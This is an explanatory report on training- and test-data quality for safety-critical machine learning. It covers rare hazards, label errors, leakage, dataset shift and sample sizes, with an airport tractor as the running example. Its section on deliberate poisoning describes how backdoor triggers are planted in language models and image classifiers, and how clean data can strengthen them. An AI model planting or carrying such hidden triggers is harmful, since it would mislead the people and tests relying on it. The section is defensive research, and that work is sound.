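Suppose a kneeling mechanic comes into the camera's view once every 100 hours on average. If these appearances are independent, the chance of recording none in 100 hours is *e*⁻¹, or 37 percent, and in 300 hours it is still 5 percent. A request for 300 hours of video can therefore be met without recording any kneeling mechanics. Requesting 200 pictures of kneeling people avoids this problem.

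Recording a few rare cases may not be enough. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that machine learning tends to favour common cases, because training minimises the average error. If kneeling people make up 0.5 percent of the people in the dataset, missing all of them lowers a detector's overall detection rate by only half a percentage point. The National Academies suggest setting a separate accuracy target for each operating scenario and penalising errors more heavily where they would do more harm.

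Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an established way to look for such omissions in advance. A team lists how each part of a product, or each step of a process, could fail and works out the consequences. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), apply the version used for manufacturing processes to machine learning. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries. They divide the work into eleven steps: requesting data, collecting, importing, validating and preprocessing them, then training, tuning, analysing, deploying and validating the model, and finally studying feedback from use. The entries for the first two steps include these:

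| Step | Possible failure | Result | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The request is incomplete. | The training set has gaps. | Define the problem clearly and match the request to it. |
| Request | The priorities are wrong. | The model is biased or incorrect. | Involve people who know the operation. |
| Request | The request is late or takes too long. | The data are out of date, for example because the season has changed. | Specify place, season, time of day or weather. |
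| Collection | The team collects too little. | The training set has gaps. | Sample widely, including rare events. |
| Collection | Manually collected data do not match the request. | The model learns from the wrong examples. | Automate collection and monitor it. |

For the tractor, the team would invite a ramp supervisor to the meeting because of the second row, and the supervisor would probably soon mention kneeling mechanics. The team then rates each failure for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. It acts first on the failures with the highest numbers.

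Multiplying the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection can mislead. On the usual scales of 1 to 10, a lack of pictures of kneeling mechanics might rate 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which gives 210. Blurred pictures that slow down the annotators might rate 3, 9 and 8, which gives 216. The blurred pictures then rank above a gap in the data that could lead to a death, so a team should consider severity before the product. The occurrence rating is also largely a guess for a new dataset. The Department of Defense avoids failure probabilities for software for much the same reason.

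The template does not include labelling among its eleven steps, although labelling is a major source of error, and label cleaning appears only as an example under preprocessing. Some countermeasures are also poorly matched to the failures they address. For example, the template's countermeasure for inadequate preparation of the input attributes is to document all transformations, which helps engineers find mistakes but does not prevent them. The method still needs an applied proof of concept, as Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge, so for now it is most useful as a checklist.

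### Which missing data would be dangerous?

The ML FMEA examines the process, so a team could follow every step and still not know which pictures matter most. Carter, Chan and colleagues, who work for the US Army's aviation and missile centre and an engineering contractor, address the dataset's content in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets* (Journal of System Safety, *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems*, 2023). They object that most techniques for judging a dataset count attributes without considering what happens if a particular attribute is absent.

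Their data hazard analysis takes place before anyone chooses sources or collects data. The team starts with the hazards already identified for the whole system, the data requirements and the plan for obtaining the data. For each attribute, sample, signal and source, the team then asks how it could be missing or wrong and traces the effect on the learned component and the system. The collectors use the results to decide which data to seek first.

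Carter and colleagues, for example, use CV-HAZOP, a list of computer vision hazards that applies HAZOP's guide words to cameras and scenes. Each of its 1,469 entries gives a location, a guide word, a consequence and a risk. For the tractor, the location "light source" with the guide word "no" might produce the entry "people beside an unlit aircraft do not stand out from the background". Once the dataset exists, engineers check it against the list. They can fill a gap with synthetic pictures or add a requirement elsewhere in the system, such as floodlights on the tractor. They report any remaining gap to the certification authority.

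This gives reviewers something to compare a folder of two million images with. It does not specify how many pictures of unlit aircraft are enough, and it depends on experts thinking of the hazard. Carter and colleagues present the method to prompt discussion and do not apply it to a working system, so its benefit has yet to be measured.

### Wrong and inconsistent labels

An annotator can omit the box around an object, misplace it, or give it the wrong label. The effect of these mistakes depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern.

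Suppose annotators fail to mark 2 percent of the people in the tractor's training pictures. If they miss people at random, the detector will probably still learn to recognise people of every kind, because the other 98 percent are marked correctly. If the unmarked 2 percent are all the wheelchair users in the pictures, the detector learns to treat wheelchair users as background and the tractor fails to stop for them, even though the labels are just as complete.

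The same mistake in the test labels hides the problem. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people, and the 20 who use wheelchairs have no bounding box. A detector that misses those 20 but finds everyone else can get a perfect score, while a better detector that finds all 1,000 is counted as making 20 false alarms.

Inconsistent labels can keep a detector's output below the threshold for braking. Suppose annotators mark half-hidden people as "person" in half of otherwise similar pictures. With the usual classification loss, the average loss on these pictures is −½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the detector assigns to "person", and it is lowest at *p* = 0.5. If the tractor brakes only above 0.6, a detector that minimises this loss will never make it brake for a half-hidden person. A written labelling rule would prevent this, as would having two people label the same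 sample and compare their answers.

In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the test labels in ten widely used datasets were wrong. Engineers cannot use a test set with that many wrong labels to confirm that a component errs only once in a thousand cases.

*Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* (Werner, Schumeg et al., 2024) describes six measures of data quality, each running from 0 to 1: consistent representation, completeness, accuracy of the inputs, accuracy of the labels, share of unique samples and balance between classes. It also describes methods, developed for the US Army, for degrading a dataset to a chosen value on a measure and then measuring how the component performs. This is valuable because the harm from a given fault depends on the task. But the tractor's developers would learn nothing about wheelchairs from degrading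 labels at random, so they should also remove the labels of one group at a time.

### Cues that stand in for the real object

The yellow vest is a misleading cue, like the snow that a classifier used to identify a bear. Such a cue appears with the object in the training pictures, and usually in the test pictures, but the object can appear without it when the component is in use.

Joining datasets can easily create a misleading correlation between the source of an image and its label. In a well-known medical example from 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking images only by the hospital they came from gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient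 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly from traces in the images that had nothing to do with the lungs. A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

In a clinic, a sick patient could get a dangerously low score because the image resembles those from the hospital with few cases. The fall to 0.815 may have had other causes too, since patients and labelling also differ between hospitals. Still, the result is a good reason to compare the share of each class in every source before combining the sources.

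The National Academies recommend testing for such shortcuts by changing the background or other irrelevant parts of an input. The tractor's engineers could recolour the vests in test pictures and, if the scores collapse, photograph people in other clothes. Tools that highlight the parts of an image behind a decision can also help. However, engineers would need to suspect the vest before they thought to recolour it, and some cues are much harder to think of.

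### Copies shared by training and test data

Leakage occurs when training items, or near-copies of them, get into the test set. Suppose 30 percent of test items are near-copies, which a component answers with 99 percent accuracy, and it answers the rest with 80 percent accuracy. The test reports

0.30 × 99% + 0.70 × 80% = 85.7%

The component will be only 80 percent accurate on new cases. It will make 20 errors per 100 cases, 40 percent more than the reported 14.3.

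Leakage can also lead developers to choose the wrong component. A competing component with 88 percent accuracy on the copies and 84 percent on new items would score 85.2 percent and lose the comparison, even though it is the safer choice.

Near-copies often end up in both the training and test sets even when file names are handled carefully. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes how they arise in driving data from almost identical frames of one video sequence and from separate recordings of the same part of a city. The Cityscapes dataset avoids the second problem by assigning each city to only one set.

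*Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found that 56,368 of the 60,317 validation images (93 percent) in a collection of aerial images for mapping buildings were also in the training set. Several published methods reproduced mistakes in the training labels, which is strong evidence that they had memorised those labels. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reported that models that draw road maps from a car's sensors did significantly worse when the training and test data came from separate places.

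Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, give the most detailed measurement of overlap between training and test scenes for driving. They found that 89.6 percent of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for software that plans a car's path directly from its sensor data, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The overlap was too large to fix by deleting the affected test scenes, so they divided the benchmark's four cities into separate regions for training, validation and testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2 percent.

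They then trained each model twice, once on the original training set and once on the new one, which is about the same size. They compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. None of these scenes was in either training set, but the original set could have included other drives through the same places. The maximum score is 100, and a scene that scores zero is a complete failure.

| Model | Score, original training | Score, separate places | Complete failures, original training | Complete failures, separate places |
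|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP, which has no camera or lidar | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The last two columns matter more for safety. DrivoR's complete failures doubled, although it lost only 3.4 points. For DiffusionDrive, nearly half of the lost points came from planned paths that left the road by at least half a metre.

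Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its small loss is a rough measure of the effect of changing the training set alone. The rest of the other models' loss seems to come from memory of particular places. DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, but by 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the original set also drew roads that no camera could see. Training DiffusionDrive without the map-drawing task left its gap almost unchanged, so developers cannot solve the problem this way.

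In an earlier experiment, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a test that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. But when Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes, both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so perhaps a third of the drop is unrelated to recognising places. The two experiments used different models and tests, and the effect on re-rendered scenes is still unknown.

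The four models kept the same ranking under both kinds of training, so the reversal in the invented example is possible but not the normal result. But a developer cannot tell from a correct ranking alone whether a car will stay on the road. Memory of a place could also become dangerous after roadworks, if the component plans a path along the old road layout. Poh and colleagues did not test this.

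### Lost versions and ageing data

Provenance is the record of which sensor produced an item, where and when, who labelled it, and how it was then processed. Suppose a supplier reports that one camera had the wrong calibration throughout March, and 40,000 of the two million pictures in the tractor's dataset are affected. With provenance records, engineers can find those pictures, remove or correct them, and retrain. Without the records, they have to search for the faulty pictures by their appearance or keep training on them.

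Version records matter too, because correcting one group of samples can change how a component behaves on other inputs. Carter and colleagues cite a well-known warning among machine-learning engineers that "changing anything changes everything". A component trained on a corrected dataset therefore needs to be tested again, including on cases the correction did not concern.

Even a well-documented dataset becomes outdated. Nagy gives the example of a face recogniser trained on pictures of a boy who has since become a man. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop, or "data flywheel", that many autonomous-driving companies use to keep their data current. The company flags wrong predictions made in use, sends the corresponding recordings back for relabelling, retrains the model and installs the new version.

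The loop corrects only errors that somebody or something notices. If the tractor fails to detect a mechanic who happens to step aside, there may be no alarm and no new training picture. The loop can also spoil the test set if engineers add failed test cases to the training data, because those cases are no longer new to the component. Schmitt and colleagues advise against letting a component keep learning by itself in service, since it could acquire untested behaviour.

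### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can create the same kinds of fault on purpose. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that link a trigger, such as a particular sticker, to a wrong answer. The component behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests may not reveal the attack.

Poisoned data can come from the public web or from outside contractors who write or label examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, 250 documents made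 up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

The attack therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training to make models comply with harmful requests. If the result carries over to images, a percentage limit gives little protection, because a buyer who accepts up to 0.1 percent bad items would accept up to 2,000 in a dataset of two million.

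*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., November 2026) reported that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. The researchers took a language model that always answers in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered 72 percent of Michael's questions in German and none of the other users'.

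A related effect appeared in an experiment on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poisoned data were 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. When the patch appeared on other digits, the network classified 9.8 percent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5 percent. Adding 9,000 pictures of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2 percent, so the amount of data did not cause the increase.

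With the poison alone, the network can learn that the digits 0 to 4 now count as 7, and it has no need to use the patch. The clean pictures rule out that explanation and leave the patch as the only clue. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple formula for *L*, the share of the unwanted behaviour that the model learns to show after the trigger:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

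*P* is the number of poisoned examples and *N* the number of clean ones. The value of *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a close match. The constants *a* and *c* express how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With *a* set to 50 and *c* to 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3 percent, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76 percent. These figures are close to the results of the experiment with German, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match does not confirm the formula.

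In the digit experiment, the patch almost always made the network read the digits 0 to 4 as 7, whether or not the poisoned data was mixed with clean pictures. Adding clean pictures spread the effect to digits that the attacker had never altered. A buyer who tested only those other digits could have approved the poisoned batch. Buyers should therefore test the component trained on the final mixture as well as each supplier's data separately.

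These results may not carry over to perception. Both works deal mainly with language models, and neither involved training a detector for vehicles, aircraft or medical scans. A trigger on a real vest would have to work at different distances, angles and light levels. The digit experiment does show that the effect is not confined to language. Clarke and colleagues note that it could arise without an attacker, and they suggest removing or standardising marks that identify a source before mixing data, though they have not tested this. The same precaution would make sense for X-rays from different hospitals.

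### What records, custody and a blockchain can prove

Nagy proposes setting test data aside at random before any developer uses them, and using a blockchain to record who had access to which data, where and when. A blockchain is a shared log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. Several parties hold copies, so nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. Carter and colleagues also mention blockchain as a way to prevent leakage.

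| Measure | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Which sensor, supplier and annotator an item came from, if the entry is true | That the label is correct |
| Digital fingerprint of a file | That the file has not changed since someone recorded the fingerprint | That the file was sound then, or that no near-copy of it exists |
| Independent custody of test data | That developers did not tune the component on those items, if the access rules held | That the items include rare hazards or differ enough from the training data |
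| Blockchain | That nobody has secretly altered the log | That the first entry was true, or that nobody copied data outside the system |

A blockchain would not detect that a dishonest supplier had poisoned a picture before submitting it, but investigators could later use the log to find every other picture from that supplier. Within a single organisation, a signed log kept by the test team would give most of this protection at lower cost. A blockchain makes more sense when several contractors handle the data and none of them trusts another to keep the log. Nagy reports no trial of the idea.

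Random selection can cause leakage even if no developer ever sees the test set. If the pool consists of video frames and the test team draws 10 percent of them at random, about 99 percent of the test frames from the middle of a clip will have an almost identical neighbour left in the training pool, because the chance that both neighbours were also drawn is about 1 percent. The team should instead draw whole clips or, better, all the footage from selected airports. Schmitt and colleagues go further and, like the National Academies, recommend an independently collected and curated dataset for validation.

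If live recordings are scarce, Nagy would consider reserving all of them for testing. That makes the test more realistic, but developers must then train entirely on simulated data, and the component may learn cues that exist only in the simulator.

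## How can one tell whether training data reflect deployed conditions?

Training and test data can have no items in common and still both be missing the same conditions. To look for such a gap, engineers first have to write down where and when the system is supposed to work, which the car industry calls the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD for the airport tractor might include paved aprons, speeds up to 25 km/h, day and night, rain but not snow, and people on foot anywhere. When snow starts to fall, the tractor has left its ODD and should stop or hand over to a driver.

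An ODD describes the conditions the tractor is intended to work in, while deployed conditions are those it actually meets, including unforecast snow. Engineers can compare a dataset with the ODD before the tractor enters service, but they need recordings from the field to compare it with deployed conditions. *MLEAP final deliverable* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), a report for the European aviation regulator, describes training data as samples of the operational context. This description is useful because a sample can be too small or come from the wrong place.

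Training and test sets also need different proportions of conditions. A training set needs enough examples of every condition, so developers may include far more kneeling mechanics than the tractor will encounter. A test set used to estimate how often the tractor will fail needs the conditions in their real proportions, unless testers weight the results to match. Nagy wants the proportions in the training data to match those of the mission. That seems too strict for rare and dangerous cases, which already tend to get too little weight in training.

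### Three forms of dataset shift

Let *x* be an input and *y* the right answer. The joint distribution of the two can be written in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(*x*) = P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*)

Dataset shift means that this distribution differs between training and use. Researchers usually distinguish three forms, according to which factor changes:

- In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) does not. The tractor's developers recorded in summer, and winter brings more dark pictures, but a person in a dark picture is still a person.
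- In label shift, P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) does not. People look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them.
- In concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes. The airport gives an old hand signal a new meaning, so the same picture now calls for a different action.

Label shift can be serious even when a network's error rates stay the same. Suppose the Navy robot's recognition network accepts the recipient 90 percent of the time and a stranger 5 percent of the time. In a test with equal numbers of recipients and strangers, 95 percent of the people it accepts are recipients. On a street where one person in 100 is the recipient, that figure falls to 15 percent, so most of the people it accepts are strangers.

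Smith and colleagues name dataset shift and insufficient validation as two likely causes of unexpected hazardous outputs, and trace both to misconceptions about the operating environment or the system. Nagy and Miller (2021) list "unrepresentative datasets" and "lack of rare examples" separately in a table of root causes of AI failures in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*. They are right to separate them, because a small dataset can match the proportions of deployed conditions closely and still contain no example of a rare but fatal one.

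### The Navy's alignment test

In 2021, Nagy proposed two numerical checks on training data for the Navy's invented delivery program. The Training Set Alignment Test (TSAT) asks whether the attributes that matter most in operation are also the ones that occur most often in the samples. It works as follows for each class:

1. Experts choose a scale from 1 to *m* and grade the attributes by importance. The most important gets *m*, the next *m* − 1, and so on.
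2. Once the training set exists, developers count how often each attribute occurs and grade the attributes by frequency on the same scale.
3. They multiply the two grades of each attribute, add up the products and convert the sum into a percentage, where 100 percent is a perfect match.

Nagy calls a score below 25 percent extremely poor and would accept nothing below 50 percent. The sandbox's training data for the class "loading the robots onto the trucks" scored 80 percent, which Nagy calls high.

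Whether 80 percent is high depends on the formula. Nagy likens the calculation to a matched filter, a signal-processing method that multiplies a signal by a template and adds up the products. The following check assumes that the test divides this sum by its value for a perfect match:

score = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢ²

Here *a*ᵢ is an attribute's grade for importance and *b*ᵢ its grade for frequency. With 17 attributes graded from 1 to 17, the sum of squares is 1,785. If the training data completely reverse the required order, the products are 1 × 17, 2 × 16 and so on, which add up to 969. The score is then 969/1,785, or 54 percent, so the worst possible order passes the 50 percent limit.

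| Order of attributes in the training data | Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the required order | 100% | 1 |
| Any order that gives the published score | 80% | 0.13 |
| Random order, on average | 77% | 0 |
| Reversed | 54% | −1 |

Rank correlation is a standard measure of agreement between two orders. On this reading, 80 percent is barely better than a random order of the attributes. If the list held only the ten attributes that Nagy assigns to the loading class, a random order would average 79 percent. A later example from Nagy for the same class scored 8.3 out of 10, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 for a list of 17 attributes.

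The assumption may be wrong. If it were right, no score could fall below 25 percent as long as both lists contain the same attributes, so Nagy's lowest band would be pointless. But the procedure also lets developers grade only some of the attributes, for example the five most important and the five most frequent. The low band then makes sense, because the score could be zero if the two lists have nothing in common. The order of the attributes would hardly matter in that case, because the top five get grades of 13 to 17 on a 17-point scale, and reversing them still gives 98 percent. Whether or not the assumption is right, a program for which the order matters should report the rank correlation instead.

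A better formula would not fix the larger problem that the test compares the training data with the experts' ranking, which nobody has compared with conditions in the field. In the sandbox, the ranking also guided the design of the simulations that produced the samples, so a high score mainly confirms that the simulations matched their design. The test also counts whether an attribute is present but ignores its value, so rainfall would get the top grade for frequency even if every sample recorded zero rainfall.

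### Source to Attribute Ratios and the missing-data tables

The second check, Source to Attribute Ratios (StAR-n), concerns groups of attributes. The *n* is the number of groups, such as two for primary and secondary. For each class, developers calculate two ratios for the primary group:

σ = number of primary attributes / number of all attributes

δ = number of primary instances / number of all instances

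They then plot the class as a point on a ten-by-ten grid, which the program coloured green, yellow and red when it wrote its requirements. For a green point, the developer shows the data, the success rates and the alignment score. A yellow point also requires an argument that the backup attributes can handle the unexpected. A red point requires all of this and a plan for supervising or monitoring the component. In the sandbox, two classes were green, two were yellow and one was red.

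The loading class has five primary and five secondary attributes, so σ is 0.5. If the developers run twice as many simulations for the primary group as for the secondary one, a ratio that Nagy suggests considering, δ is about 0.67. The program decides whether the point (0.5, 0.67) is green, so the colours have no fixed meaning. Nagy presents some of the resulting questions as discussion points without right or wrong answers. The discussion may well be useful, because developers who call one group more important but simulate both equally often should explain why.

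One of Nagy's guidelines suggests merging any group that makes up less than 5 percent of the attributes into another group. This could hide a hazard, because a small group of last-resort attributes may be all the component has left in an emergency, and after the merger nobody would see how well the component works with those alone.

Nagy lists both checks among the nine tasks of the development plan, along with the tables of missing and sparse data, which give required and actual figures. A contract that adopted the plan would therefore include them all.

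The success rates for each mixture of attributes are the most useful part of the tables because developers can combine them with field data. In this invented example for the class "walking", the last two columns show how often each mixture occurs in the test set and in real storms.

| Attributes available | Required success | Measured success | Share of test samples | Share of runs in storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
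| Primary only | 95% ± 2 | 96% | 80% | 40% |
| Mostly primary | 92% ± 2 | 91% | 15% | 30% |
| Mostly secondary | 85% ± 2 | 78% | 5% | 30% |

The overall success rate is 94 percent on the test set and 89 percent in storms, so the error rate nearly doubles. The failure in the last row barely affects the test average. The storm figure assumes that storms change only the proportion of cases in each row, not the success rate within each row. If rain also blurs the camera that supplies a secondary attribute, the real figure will be lower.

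### How many combinations did the sandbox have to cover?

Nagy's argument for setting priorities depends on the number of possible combinations of present and absent attributes, which the paper gives as 9,580. The entries in the five rows of Nagy's table add up to only 9,331. The printed row totals add up to 9,435, apparently because they also include the numbers of attributes. For the loading class, for example, the entries add up to 801 but the printed total is 821, a difference of 5 + 5 + 10. The text gives the range per class as 821 to 2,026, although one class has a total of 3,384.

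These slips hardly matter, but the method of counting does. The loading class apparently uses five attributes at a time, at least two of them primary. The calculation chooses which primary attributes to keep, then fills the remaining places from all the others, including the other primary ones. It therefore counts a pattern with three primary attributes and two secondary ones four times, once for each pair of primary attributes it could keep and once for keeping all three. If each pattern is counted only once, the loading class has 226 patterns and the five classes together have 1,483.

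The sandbox's 15,000 samples therefore provide about ten per pattern on average, whereas the published figure of 9,580 patterns implies fewer than two. If all patterns were equally likely, 15,000 random samples would probably include all 1,483 patterns, but they would miss about 2,000 if there were 9,580. Nagy's training set may have represented which attributes are present better than the paper suggests, although covering the attributes' values is much harder.

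### Coverage of combinations of conditions

Cofer points out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that running all of a neural network's code does not reveal insufficient data. The US standards institute NIST (2023) therefore recommends covering the space of inputs instead. Nobody can test every complete combination of conditions, so testers cover combinations of two, three or four at a time.

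Suppose the tractor's engineers describe each recording by light (day, dusk or night), weather (dry, rain or fog) and place (apron, tunnel or depot). There are 27 complete combinations and 27 pairs, such as "night and rain". Each recording includes three pairs, so nine well-chosen recordings can cover every pair, but they cover only a third of the complete combinations. A detector that fails only at night in the rain on the apron could pass a test built this way.

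A component with 17 inputs of ten values each has 13,600 pairs of values, 680,000 triples and 23.8 million combinations of four. If every value in 15,000 samples were drawn at random with equal probability, the samples would probably contain every triple but miss about 22 percent of the combinations of four. Values in real recordings are far less evenly distributed, so more combinations would be missing.

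Coverage can also help compare two datasets. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* applies it to transfer learning, where engineers want to predict how a model trained on one dataset will perform in a new environment. If recordings from a new airport contain 400 pairs of conditions and 30 of them never occur in the tractor's training data, the training data miss 7.5 percent of the pairs recorded there. The direction of the comparison matters because pairs that occur only in the training data are mostly harmless.

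Some evidence suggests that such gaps predict a loss of performance. In an experiment on RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft, leaving out a type of landscape or a time of day significantly affected the share of aircraft that a detector found, but leaving out certain viewing angles did not. A coverage figure counts both kinds of gap equally, so engineers can use it to decide where to look but not to predict how much accuracy they will lose. It also counts a combination as covered after a single example, and it includes only conditions that somebody thought to record.

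### Comparing training data with field data

Engineers can compare training and field data without specifying in advance which conditions might differ. One method is to mix equal numbers of training and field samples and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If its accuracy on samples it was not trained on is no better than 50 percent, it cannot distinguish the two sets. If its accuracy is much higher, engineers can examine the samples it identifies most confidently.

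The classifier's accuracy can overstate or understate the hazard. If the field cameras print the date in a new typeface, the classifier will reach 100 percent accuracy, although the change may not affect the tractor's detector at all. If the two sets differ only in a deadly condition that occurs in one of every 10,000 field samples and never in training, even the best possible classifier could reach only 50.005 percent, and no test on a realistic number of samples could distinguish that from chance. Comparing whole distributions works well for finding common differences, but many of the hazards are rare.

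In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Stephan Rabanser and colleagues compared many such tests on image data. The best method overall compared the trained component's outputs on the two sets instead of the raw images. This makes sense because it leaves out differences that don't affect those outputs.

Detecting a shift does not show how many errors it will cause. Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this in 2022. They choose a confidence threshold such that, on labelled test data, the share of samples above it equals the component's accuracy. The share of unlabelled field samples above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy. On a range of benchmarks, this method's errors were two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods. However, they also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about the shift. When the hand signal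 takes on a new meaning, for example, the pictures and the component's confidence scores stay the same, but the component is now wrong every time.

### Tests at new sites

Labelled data from places not used in training give the most direct evidence. WILDS, a set of benchmarks that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released in 2021, includes a task of detecting tumours in images of tissue. Accuracy on this task was 93 percent on new images from the hospitals in the training data and 70 percent on images from another hospital. In the same year, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis warning system on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported, and it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. The driving models that Poh and colleagues retrained on separate places also had complete failures more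 often.

Tests at familiar sites can still often help developers choose between models. John Miller and colleagues compared many models under many shifts in 2021 and found that models that did better on familiar data usually did better on new data too. The relation was often close to a straight line, though the tissue pictures were among the exceptions. However, developers should not quote accuracy on familiar data as a forecast of accuracy in the field.

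The number of sites limits what new-site tests can establish. If the tractor performs well at ten new airports chosen at random, up to 26 percent of all airports could still be unsuitable, at 95 percent confidence. Recording more hours at the same ten airports would not lower that figure. Airports that volunteer for a trial are also probably tidier than the rest, which would make them an unrepresentative sample.

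### How many samples are enough?

Suppose a dangerous condition occurs in one of every 10,000 samples. The chance that 15,000 independent samples contain none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^15,000 ≈ *e*^−1.5 ≈ 22%

If there are 100 conditions of this kind, a dataset of that size will lack about 22 of them. Doubling the dataset to 30,000 examples reduces the chance of missing a given condition to 5 percent, but provides only three examples of it on average, which is very little to learn from.

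If a component fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance of 3,000 tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. They would need about three billion tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a component meets the one-in-a-billion rates in safety standards.

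All of this holds only if the tests are independent draws from deployed conditions. If all 3,000 tests were run in dry weather, they would not reveal that the component fails in every storm. If 10 percent of deployed runs were in storms, the failure rate in use would then be at least 10 percent, a hundred times the supposed limit.

Near-duplicate tests also weaken the conclusion. If the 3,000 tests are video frames from 30 clips, and frames from the same clip tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively run about 30 tests, and the limit becomes 9.5 percent. Nagy similarly asks developers to assess the effective sample size of training data as well as the total.

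### What simulated data can add

With simulation, a developer can produce rare cases in bulk, such as a thousand storms with a failed weather link in an afternoon. But Nagy reports that unrealistic background noise in synthetic data is a main cause of poor performance in deployed components. Simulated sensor data tend to be too clean, and adding realistic corruption is also hard. For example, if a component examines an object in a series of image slices, the blur has to be consistent from slice to slice, and developers may need hundreds of variations for one attribute.

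More simulated tests do not solve this. A million simulated deliveries without a failure put the failure rate in the simulation below 0.0003 percent, but they don't test the system on a kind of mud that the simulation's programmers left out.

Nagy suggests creating variations with a method inspired by generative adversarial networks. In such a network, one part generates artificial samples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The second part works like the classifier that compares training and field data, but its output is used to improve the simulation. This can make ordinary samples more realistic. It is less promising for rare conditions because the method learns from recordings, which may not exist for those conditions.

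Developers can check a simulation by repeating a random sample of its cases in the real world. The most important cases are those that the component passes in simulation but fails in reality. Tian and colleagues instead measured how many simulated failures were real, by repeating Apollo's simulated violations on a real car. Their result supports using simulation to find faults, but it doesn't estimate how many faults the simulation missed.

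### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not determine that she was walking into the car's lane. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for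 false alarms.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her mobile phone. It also faulted Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising operators poorly and having no measures against their growing complacency. It listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as further factors. It did not name the training data as a cause.

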